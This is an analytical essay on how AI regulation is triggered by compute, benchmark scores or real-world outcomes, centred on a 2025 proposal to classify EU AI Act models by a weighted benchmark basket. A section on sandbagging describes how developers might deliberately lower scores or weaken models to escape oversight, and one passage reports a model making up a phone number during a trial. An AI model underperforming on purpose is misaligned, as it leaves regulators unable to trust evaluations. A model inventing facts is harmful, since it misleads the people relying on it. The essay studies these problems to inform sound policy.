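# Real-world capability thresholds and benchmark scores as triggers for AI regulation

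## What a regulatory trigger is and two ways to write one

A regulatory trigger is a fact that, once established, brings a legal duty into force. Most regulation has one. An American bank with $250 billion or more in assets comes under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A children's product breaks American law if any part a child can reach contains more than 100 parts per million of lead. In both cases somebody measures a quantity and compares it with a number in the law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and admit that thresholds are crude, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold draws a sharp line.

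Rules on advanced AI need triggers because their duties would make no sense for simple systems such as spam filters. A developer of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, may have to test them for dangerous abilities, report the results to a government, guard the model's files against theft or delay a release. Some of these duties are set by law, and others are promises that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have made in published safety policies. Both kinds need triggers. Lawmakers worry about events in the world, such as an amateur making a biological weapon, but they can easily measure only facts about the model.

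### One duty, written three ways

A hypothetical law requires developers to give a government institute thirty days to examine a model before releasing it. A drafter could decide which models the law covers in any of these ways.

- An outcome threshold names a real-world effect that a model makes possible. The duty applies if the model gives people without specialist training substantial help towards making a biological weapon.
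- A score threshold names a test and a result. The duty applies if the model answers at least 70% of the questions on a particular virology test correctly.
- A compute threshold names an amount of arithmetic. The duty applies if the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model.

Legal texts have mixed these forms. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares several examples. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, used an outcome threshold when it described models capable of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the order's reporting duties used a placeholder threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the Department of Commerce could write a better one.

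Thresholds based only on benchmark scores are harder to find. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A draft bill that the California Senate passed in May 2024 relied partly on benchmarks. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models that developers could reasonably expect to match a 2024 model of that size on commonly used benchmarks, but it didn't specify which benchmarks or what scores. The State Assembly later replaced the benchmark clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators consider benchmark results alongside a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

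Writers in this field use terms inconsistently. Many use "capability threshold" for both outcome and score thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, uses "outcome-based thresholds" in a narrower sense, to describe Meta's approach of listing intolerable outcomes and then assessing whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to one of them.

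### Why lawmakers mostly chose compute

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the reasons for using compute thresholds. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, and every developer needs it. It is a number that the developer can estimate before training starts and that others can in principle check afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

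The weakness is that the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. The same article cites research that estimated that better algorithms provide a gain equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance drops tenfold in about two and a half years, or by spring 2026 if counted from the October 2023 order. Developments have roughly matched that timeline. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

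McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. This somewhat weakens the claim that others can check compute. They could do so with access to the developer's or the data centre's records, but without it they had been guessing.

### Measuring help

Compute at least has a unit. "Substantial help" has none until somebody supplies it, and the usual choice is uplift, the gain in people's success at a task when they have an AI model:

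uplift = success rate with the AI model − success rate at the baseline

The baseline is the set of tools and information that the comparison group may use. Suppose 100 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with only a search engine, and 18 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with the search engine and a new AI model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 12 percentage points. Now suppose the comparison group may also use last year's freely available AI model, and 26 of them succeed. The new model's uplift falls to 4 points, even though 30 of the novices using it still succeed.

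A rule that refers to "uplift" also has to specify the baseline. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that it is unclear whether the baseline for an increase in risk should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include the developer's own or only those of its competitors. Counting the systems that competitors are expected to release would be worse still, since each company could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others were about to.

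They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, and uplift should be stated that way too. A model that raises novices' success rate from one in a thousand to two in a thousand has doubled it, but the uplift is only a tenth of a percentage point. Their own example compares heart attacks with shark attacks. If deaths from each rose by 5%, the rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse, because heart attacks kill so many more people to begin with.

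### From acceptable risk to a test result

Koessler and colleagues, who wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, work backwards from harm to decide why a duty should take effect at, say, 12 points of uplift rather than 5 or 50. Regulators or companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do in other industries. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The regulators or companies then build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm, to estimate the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit. Finally, evaluators test an AI model and compare the results with that level.

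A toy calculation shows the links. Every number in it is invented. Say that society will accept at most one extra chance in 1,000 per year of a successful biological attack. Say too that somebody makes a serious attempt once every fifty years, or 0.02 times a year, and that every attacker would use the AI model. The added risk per year is then the number of attempts multiplied by the uplift in each attempt's chance of success:

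0.02 × uplift = 0.001, so uplift = 0.05

The most help from a model that society can accept is 5 percentage points. Nobody can run a trial of real attacks, so evaluators look for a measurable substitute, called a proxy. They might find that models giving about that much help on harmless laboratory work tend to score around 70% on a virology test, which is where the 70% in the invented duty above comes from.

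An outcome threshold specifies what level of help from a model matters and leaves whoever applies it to decide what evidence would show that a model gives that help. With a score threshold, the drafter has already made that decision by choosing the test and the pass mark. *Legal Considerations* notes the same choice for definitions based on capabilities, which can either set specific, objective criteria for measuring the capabilities or describe them in general terms and leave the evaluation to later interpreters. Koessler and colleagues set no pass mark.

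Each further link makes the trigger easier to check but adds an assumption that can fail while the text of the law stays the same. If serious attempts really come once every ten years, the acceptable uplift in the toy calculation falls from 5 points to 1, and the 70% mark is far too lenient. If a developer trains its model on questions like those in the test, the score goes up, but the model may not give novices any more help. Compute is even further removed from risk. Koessler and colleagues treat it as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum largely agree.

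Koessler and colleagues would eventually like to regulate risk directly instead of through proxies. But risk is hard to estimate because there is little data on past incidents, and because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. For now, the paper recommends using risk limits to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Getting from a risk limit to a capability threshold still takes a good deal of judgment, and I see no way to write a trigger that removes it.

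Developers keep proposing new proxies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a suggestion from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they understand and can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so it too is only distantly related to what a novice might do with the finished product.

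### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long described the choice between fixing the test now and leaving it for later as one between rules and standards. A law against "harmful amounts of lead" in toys is a standard, because its content stays open until an official or a court applies it to a particular toy. A limit of 100 parts per million is a rule, with its content fixed in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic treatment. Rules typically take more work to create, because somebody has to work out the right content beforehand, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who judges them afterwards. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires of them.

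A score threshold is a rule. An outcome threshold is usually a standard, because someone decides what "substantial help" means only when applying the law. It can also be a rule, for example if a law requires a trial with 200 novices, a stated baseline and a limit of 5 points. Kaplow also separates this distinction from a law's complexity, since a rule can be complicated, like a weighted average of forty tests, and a standard can be simple, like "reasonably safe".

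Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, while everyone involved has to interpret a standard each time it comes up, so rules look best where the same question comes up thousands of times. Toys fit that description better than frontier models do, because only a handful of developers make frontier models. Lawmakers also have to revise a rule when the technology changes. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States controlled exports of supercomputers by the number of theoretical operations they could perform per second. *Legal Considerations* recounts that ordinary commercial machines overtook the threshold, that the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and that the measure itself eventually became obsolete, leaving the controls ineffective at best for several years. The usual US procedure for amending a regulation takes several months to several years.

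Rules still have a strong advantage, because they let a developer know what the law requires of it. Under a vague definition, some companies will do more than they have to out of caution, and others will do too little and be punished. Executive Order 14110 combined the two approaches, with a broad description in the order itself and technical conditions that an agency could update. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) generalises the idea by examining how specific each requirement should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary technical standards.

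### Three questions to ask of a trigger

A trigger's durability is how long it keeps separating the models a rule is meant to cover from those it is not. The supercomputer figure was not durable. A benchmark can fail through saturation, when leading models all score so near the ceiling that the test no longer distinguishes them. An outcome threshold can last longer, provided that its baseline does not drift.

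Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone other than the developer can establish whether a model has met the trigger. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may achieve little if the regulated company alone decides whether it is covered, citing an earlier AI policy in New York. They add that outsiders may be able to reproduce evaluation results, while checking training compute may require monitoring the machines. Timing also matters, because a developer can estimate compute before training but can test the model only afterwards, which is too late to trigger any duty about how to train it.

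Contestability is how well one party can challenge a finding using evidence that both accept. Repeating a test does not always settle a dispute. A government might rerun a virology test, get the same score as the developer, and still deny that the score has any bearing on weapons. Disputes between countries are harder to settle because there may be no court that both recognise, and often neither side would want to share the most informative biological evidence.

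## A proposal to score models on a basket of benchmarks under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks as one way to decide which models face its strictest obligations, but so far that decision has depended on a compute threshold. In 2025, three outside experts worked out how to base it on benchmark scores. Their design is unusually complete and includes a formula simple enough to check with a pocket calculator, so it shows in detail what a score threshold can and cannot do.

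### How the Act sorts models

The Act's strictest rules for model developers, whom it calls providers, apply to those with "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators may establish with technical tools such as indicators and benchmarks, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

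Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models at the time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that this threshold will move as models improve. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

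A relative threshold moves with the leading models, so it cannot go out of date in the way that the American supercomputer limit did. But it does not track danger. Suppose a model can give novices real help with a pathogen, and two years later ten other models are far better at everything. The first model is still just as useful to novices, but it may no longer count as one of the most advanced.

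The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends.

The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof, and the Commission expects the case to include benchmark results, either achieved or forecast. The argument that safeguards make the model safe does not count. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can see a draft of any rejection and respond before the decision becomes final.

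The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria, including benchmarks and other capability evaluations. Another criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Providers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons.

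Finally, the Commission can change the thresholds and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a type of regulation that it adopts itself under powers set out in the original law. Until it does, the guidelines treat the compute figure and a related figure for modified models as the only triggers for the duty to notify. A high benchmark score creates no obligation, and the main legal use of benchmarks for now is as evidence for providers, who may be able to use low scores to keep their models out of the class.

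The Commission knew early on that a compute threshold alone would not be enough. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The threshold therefore covered models that were not at the frontier and might miss some frontier models. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, already calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks.

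### Choosing the tests

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of outside experts to advise on these rules, which produced six reports. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), describes a method for deciding whether a model is among the most advanced. According to a notice at the front, the report is external advice and not Commission policy. It also leaves open whether the method would be a suitable legal test for systemic risk.

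The experts start with rules for picking benchmarks. A test should be widely accepted, which might mean more than 100 citations, and should measure either general ability or a skill that the rest of the basket doesn't cover. It should be public, so that providers can run it themselves. It should cost no more than about $1,000 to run, and one skilled person should be able to set it up and complete it within three days. It must not be saturated, which they define as the three best models all scoring within one percentage point of the ceiling.

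Six tests make up the suggested basket:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest fifth of a five-level mathematics test.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.
- SWE-Bench-verified asks a model to fix problems in real software. The experts would use 50 of its 500 tasks to save money.
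- MLE-Bench covers machine-learning engineering, again in a reduced version.

Publishing a test makes its questions more likely to end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest the regulator might keep hidden test sets as a check. That would help, but providers could no longer reproduce the whole result themselves.

The saturation rule is also looser than it looks. The experts wrote that HumanEval had plausibly stopped separating frontier models by May 2025, yet the test easily passes their rule, because the three best scores in their data are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. Tests contain mislabelled questions, so the practical ceiling may be several points below 100%. The experts would let the regulator lower the ceiling for that reason, but this requires judgment in a rule that was supposed to be mechanical.

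None of the six tests concerns weapons or cyberattacks. That suits the Act's definition, which depends only on whether a model is among the most advanced. But it also makes the total score, like compute, only a distant proxy for risk. Unlike compute, the score does reflect better algorithms and data.

### Turning four scores into one

For their worked example, the experts ran the first four tests on 33 models and combined the results using principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce many related measurements to a few. Each model is treated as a point whose four coordinates are its test scores. The points form a shape like a long cigar, because a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too. The analysis finds the cigar's long axis, and a model's position along it becomes its overall score.

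Before doing this, the experts rescaled the tests so that one with widely spread results would not dominate. The four tests then turned out to matter almost equally, contributing 26%, 25%, 25% and 23%. Converted back to ordinary test scores, with 1 meaning that every answer is right, the formula is:

score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

Here P is the score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. GPQA-diamond has the biggest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closer together, so each point is more informative about a model's rank. Subtracting 5.25 puts the average of the 33 models at zero.

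The long axis accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and the next two axes for 18% and 6%. The total therefore largely leaves out nearly a third of the variation, such as a model being unusually good at mathematics for its general level. The method also takes no account of harm. The weights depend on how the scores of these 33 models varied, so a different set of models would give somewhat different weights.

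Because the four tests contribute almost equally, Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that gives each a quarter of the weight, which they think would lose very little. The simpler version looks like the better choice for a law, because a company could see immediately why its model was or wasn't covered.

### Where to draw the line

The formula ranks models, and a threshold determines which of them count as "most advanced". The experts set the threshold at the score of a reference model that the regulator considers to be right on the border. As an illustration they chose OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99. They call the choice arbitrary and add that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic.

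The choice of reference model strongly affects how many models meet the threshold. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models do, counting GPT-4o itself. With o1-preview, an early version of o1 that is also in the data, only two do. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the enforcement authority, which would have to make it on legal, policy and risk grounds rather than statistical ones. Companies near the threshold would have a strong incentive to lobby over it.

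To spare weaker models the full set of tests, the experts add tiers. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is excluded immediately. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that pass go on to the remaining tests and the formula. The percentages are illustrative, and they leave little margin. GPT-4o scored 47.6% on MATH-level-5, so a result three points lower would have excluded the model that defines the threshold.

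### A close call

Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, finished just below GPT-4o. The table works through the formula for both.

| Test | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score | Mistral Large's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
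| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Total after subtracting 5.25 | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

The experts used unrounded weights, so their published totals are 0.99 and 0.94. The gap is 0.05 either way. Under this threshold, the extra duties would apply to GPT-4o's developer but not to Mistral.

Mistral Large scored eight points higher in mathematics and two to four points lower on each of the other tests. All else equal, it would have ranked higher if the weight on mathematics had been 3.00 instead of 2.30. The two models' unweighted averages across the four tests differ by only about a third of a percentage point.

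Now add some measurement error. Say that each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.025, or five questions on a test of 200, and that the errors are independent. The error in the total is then:

0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

That is two and a half times the gap between the models. With the threshold fixed at 0.99, Mistral Large would score above it about one time in three by chance. Hobbhahn and colleagues regard 0.025 as a large error, and they would average three runs on most of the tests to reduce it. But even with an error of 0.01 per test, Mistral Large would exceed the threshold about one time in six.

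A regulator could deal with this by treating scores within, say, 0.25 of the threshold as a reason to look more closely rather than as decisive, though this would give developers less certainty.

The scale also leaves little room to measure further progress. A model with perfect scores on all four tests would get 10.15 − 5.25 = 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, already had 3.11, more than halfway from the GPT-4o threshold to the maximum, and leading models have since covered most of the remaining distance. A threshold that has to keep rising with the frontier will reach that maximum unless somebody replaces the tests.

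### How robust is the ranking?

The experts tested their method by altering the data and checking whether the models stayed in the same order. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random error of 0.025 to every score gave a tau of 0.97, and an error of 0.05 gave 0.91. Removing any one test gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. When they removed 20 of the 33 models at random and recalculated the weights, tau averaged 0.98. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the approach is robust enough for all practical purposes.

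That seems fair for ranking models. A tau of 0.97 among 33 models means that only about nine of the 528 possible pairs have swapped places. But the order of most of the 528 pairs was never in doubt, since nobody expects a small model from 2023 to overtake o3-mini. The law depends on which side of a single threshold a model falls, and the swaps happen among models with similar scores, so Mistral could lose its exemption through a change that barely affects tau.

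Errors in how the tests are run are a more serious problem than random error. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got −2.66 in the example and finished third from last, because it kept reaching the limit on how much text it could produce before it gave an answer. It scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, whose questions have four options, so guessing would have earned about 25%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, scored 1.83 and would have been well inside the class. R1's low score matters because a benchmark trigger is supposed to catch capable models that the compute figure might miss, and DeepSeek was the Commission's example of a company that had reached the frontier with less compute.

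The experts disclose the DeepSeek failure and warn that there may be others, and there clearly are. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is listed at 81% on HumanEval and less than 3% on each of the other three tests. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. The experts filled in a few missing entries with statistical estimates, which may explain some of the odd scores. They also used these models' scores to calculate the weights, so the errors affect the published formula.

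None of this invalidates the proposal, which is presented as a proof of concept that a real implementation would have to improve on considerably. But it shows that test settings, such as how long a model may think, can matter far more than the arithmetic that follows. A regulator would have to inspect transcripts as well as totals, and different testing bodies would have to agree on the settings before comparing results.

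### Developers who want a low score

DeepSeek-R1 failed by accident, but a developer could also make its model do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Companies normally want high benchmark scores because they attract customers. A score threshold gives companies a reason to want low scores, at least for models near the threshold. The present system does too, since a provider can use poor benchmark results to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class.

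Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer might lower its model's total score. The developer might make the model itself worse, either in general or on the one test that lowers the total most. Or it might leave the model unchanged but test it with weak prompts or poor tools, so that the results understate what the model can do.

Their first answer is that publishing a low score would hurt a company's reputation, because customers would think its product was poor. This should deter a large drop, but a model near the threshold needs only a small one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 in the example, and losing about three and a half points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it below GPT-4o. The tiers make evasion easier still. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 1.34, comfortably over the threshold, but if its MMLU-Pro score had been three and a half points below the actual 68.4%,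 it would have been excluded at the first step, before anybody applied the formula. There is no suggestion that either company lowered its scores deliberately. Few customers would notice such small drops, and a company could explain them away, since advertised scores often come from more elaborate prompting than the standard procedure allows.

The second answer is to ban training on the test questions, whether to raise scores or to lower them, and to rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. Statistics could expose a model that does much worse on the official questions than on similar new ones. A careful developer would avoid that gap by weakening the model on the whole subject, for example by removing graduate-level chemistry from its training data. The model would then be worse at chemistry, so its low score on chemistry would be accurate. A developer that restores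 the ability after the assessment is more worrying, though the Commission does require a provider to notify it again if the facts behind an exemption change substantially.

Third, the experts would standardize the testing procedure. On the question-and-answer tests, the model may reason step by step, sees no worked examples and runs at a set level of randomness. These rules leave little room for deliberately bad testing. The experts admit that cheating would be easier on tests where the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. For those tests, they suggest giving the model at least a command line, a Python tool and a file editor.

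Their last answer is the strongest. If the regulator gets substantially better results than the provider did using the methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's results prevail. This would catch misreported scores and careless runs, but not a model the developer had trained to do badly, because the regulator would get the same poor results. It also would not help much if the provider openly declared a weak set-up that the rules allowed. The regulator would need to be free to try harder than the provider had.

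The proposal would also require staff and access to models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request access to models for evaluation and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers took effect. That is enough to rerun four cheap tests on a few dozen models, but probably not to investigate each model for hidden abilities. Access can also be slow, judging by the Euronews headline *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

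The Commission has another source of evidence that the experts' list of answers leaves out. It strongly advises providers who contest their classification to supply details such as the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques, and it considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. Compute is a poor measure of ability, but it is useful for spotting implausibly low scores. If a model trained with five times the threshold performed like a much smaller one, the Commission would at least have reason to question the result.

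### What the Commission has done since

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to review the scheme every six months. It would remove saturated tests from the basket and add new ones, raise the threshold as frontier models improve, and update the testing instructions to match current practice. Some models would drop out of the class each time. The report came out in October 2025, so two reviews would have been due by now.

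The Commission has moved much more slowly, even on the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that in July 2025 it was planning to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The following February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months.

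Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but Article 51, as it stood on 27 July, still contained the 10²⁵ figure and named no benchmark. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a benchmark since then, designated any model on the basis of its capabilities, or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, nevertheless uses the systemic-risk class. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had additional questions to answer.

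## How long well-known AI tests stayed informative

Well-known AI tests have become outdated in about six months. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted the regulator to review their basket of tests every six months, which seems frequent for a law. The table shows four well-known tests, and the scores in its fifth column are historical.

| Test | Released | What it asks | Human comparison | Leading score around release | Later leading score |
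|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | November 2023 | 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | Experts with doctorates: about 70% | GPT-4: about 39% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 92% (November 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 repairs to real open-source software | None | GPT-4o: about 33% | Claude Mythos Preview: 93.9% (April 2026) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Several hundred original problems by research mathematicians | Teams of mathematicians: 19% on a sample | Under 2% | 94% (September 2026) |
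| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong | Virologists: about 22% | o3: about 44% | Grok 4.1: about 61% (November 2025) |

The latest FrontierMath figure comes from Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Models soon passed the human scores. OpenAI's o1 beat the experts on GPQA-diamond ten months after the test came out. In spring 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, held a contest for about forty mathematicians, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved slightly more of the problems than the average team. On the virology test, o3 scored twice as high as the virologists when the test first appeared, even though they answered questions from their own specialties and could use the internet.

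"Expert level" is also a vague legal threshold. GPQA's diamond set was selected largely from questions that its expert reviewers had answered correctly, so their score of about 81% on it is inflated. OpenAI later recruited a new panel of experts, which scored about 70%. Its o1 model scored about 77%, so a law covering models at expert level would have applied to o1 if the baseline were the new panel's score, but not if it were the original reviewers' score.

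The FrontierMath score of OpenAI's o3 model was disputed. OpenAI reported about 25% in December 2024, but Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the released version the following April. The two evaluations used different sets of problems and different versions of o3, and OpenAI may have used more computing power per problem. OpenAI had also paid for the test's development and could see most of the problems. A court would have found it hard to decide which result to treat as o3's score.

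### Scores that bunch at the top

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, between one month and nine and a half years old. They compared the best model's score on each with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. When they considered many properties together, though, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent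 predictors, with older and shorter tests more saturated.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, the study treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 86%. Treated as 20 questions, the test has a standard error of about 10 points and an index of 0.86, which makes it saturated. With all 400 questions counted, the standard error is 2.3 points and the index is 0.05. The study sorts benchmarks into five bands, and only 18% stayed in the same band when Akhtar and colleagues counted every question. The order of the benchmarks barely changed, so the study is better evidence about which tests are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

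It also casts some doubt on whether private questions help, though Hobbhahn and colleagues had suggested them as a check. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, although only four of the 60 were private. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than others of similar age. Yet scores on FrontierMath, which had expert authors and mostly unpublished problems, rose from under 2% to 94% in 22 months.

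### Leaked answers and broken questions

SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative in a less clear-cut way. Each task describes a bug in a real program, and the model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 older tasks and kept 500 that looked sound. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

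OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not reliably solved. Engineers found serious faults in 59% of them. One task could be passed only by a program containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions. The faulty tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole test, so a model that passed all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%.

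Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it drew on the program's later release notes in its written reasoning, and those notes mention a setting that the hidden tests required. The tasks come from public software that AI developers use as training data, and every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether that gain came from leaked answers.

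OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and urged other developers to do the same. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. It failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. The model was surely better at programming than its predecessors, but part of its score measures something other than programming ability.

The recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, did not stay informative for long either. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A law that had adopted OpenAI's advice in February would already need amending. Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests that rejected correct repairs, and others had weak tests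 that accepted incomplete ones. These errors push scores in both directions, so a regulator couldn't fix the problem by moving the pass mark.

### High scores without the ability

A score can also rise without leaks or faulty questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on. The developer can use reinforcement learning to train a model on thousands of similar exercises, and the model may then do well on that kind of exercise without being much better at the messier work the test was supposed to represent.

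Benchmarks can also understate ability. A model that could do a job may fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, and few testers can afford to spend thousands of dollars on every attempt. Understating ability is the more worrying error for a safety rule, because a determined user will spend the money and get past the website's check.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to supplement benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give a model one long real-world task, help it past irrelevant obstacles and then read the record of what it did. In their first trial, a model had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, which it needed because it lost track of where some login details were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000, including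 $25 for development. Nearly all the money went on checking whether Apple had approved the app.

A trial like this would make a poor legal trigger. Two groups running it could get different results, the internet changes between attempts, and one success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. But it could show a regulator that a model can already do something its benchmark scores suggest it can't.

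### Putting old and new tests on one scale

If individual tests wear out, a regulator could set its threshold on a common scale and replace the tests underneath. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 results covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and assume that

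expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

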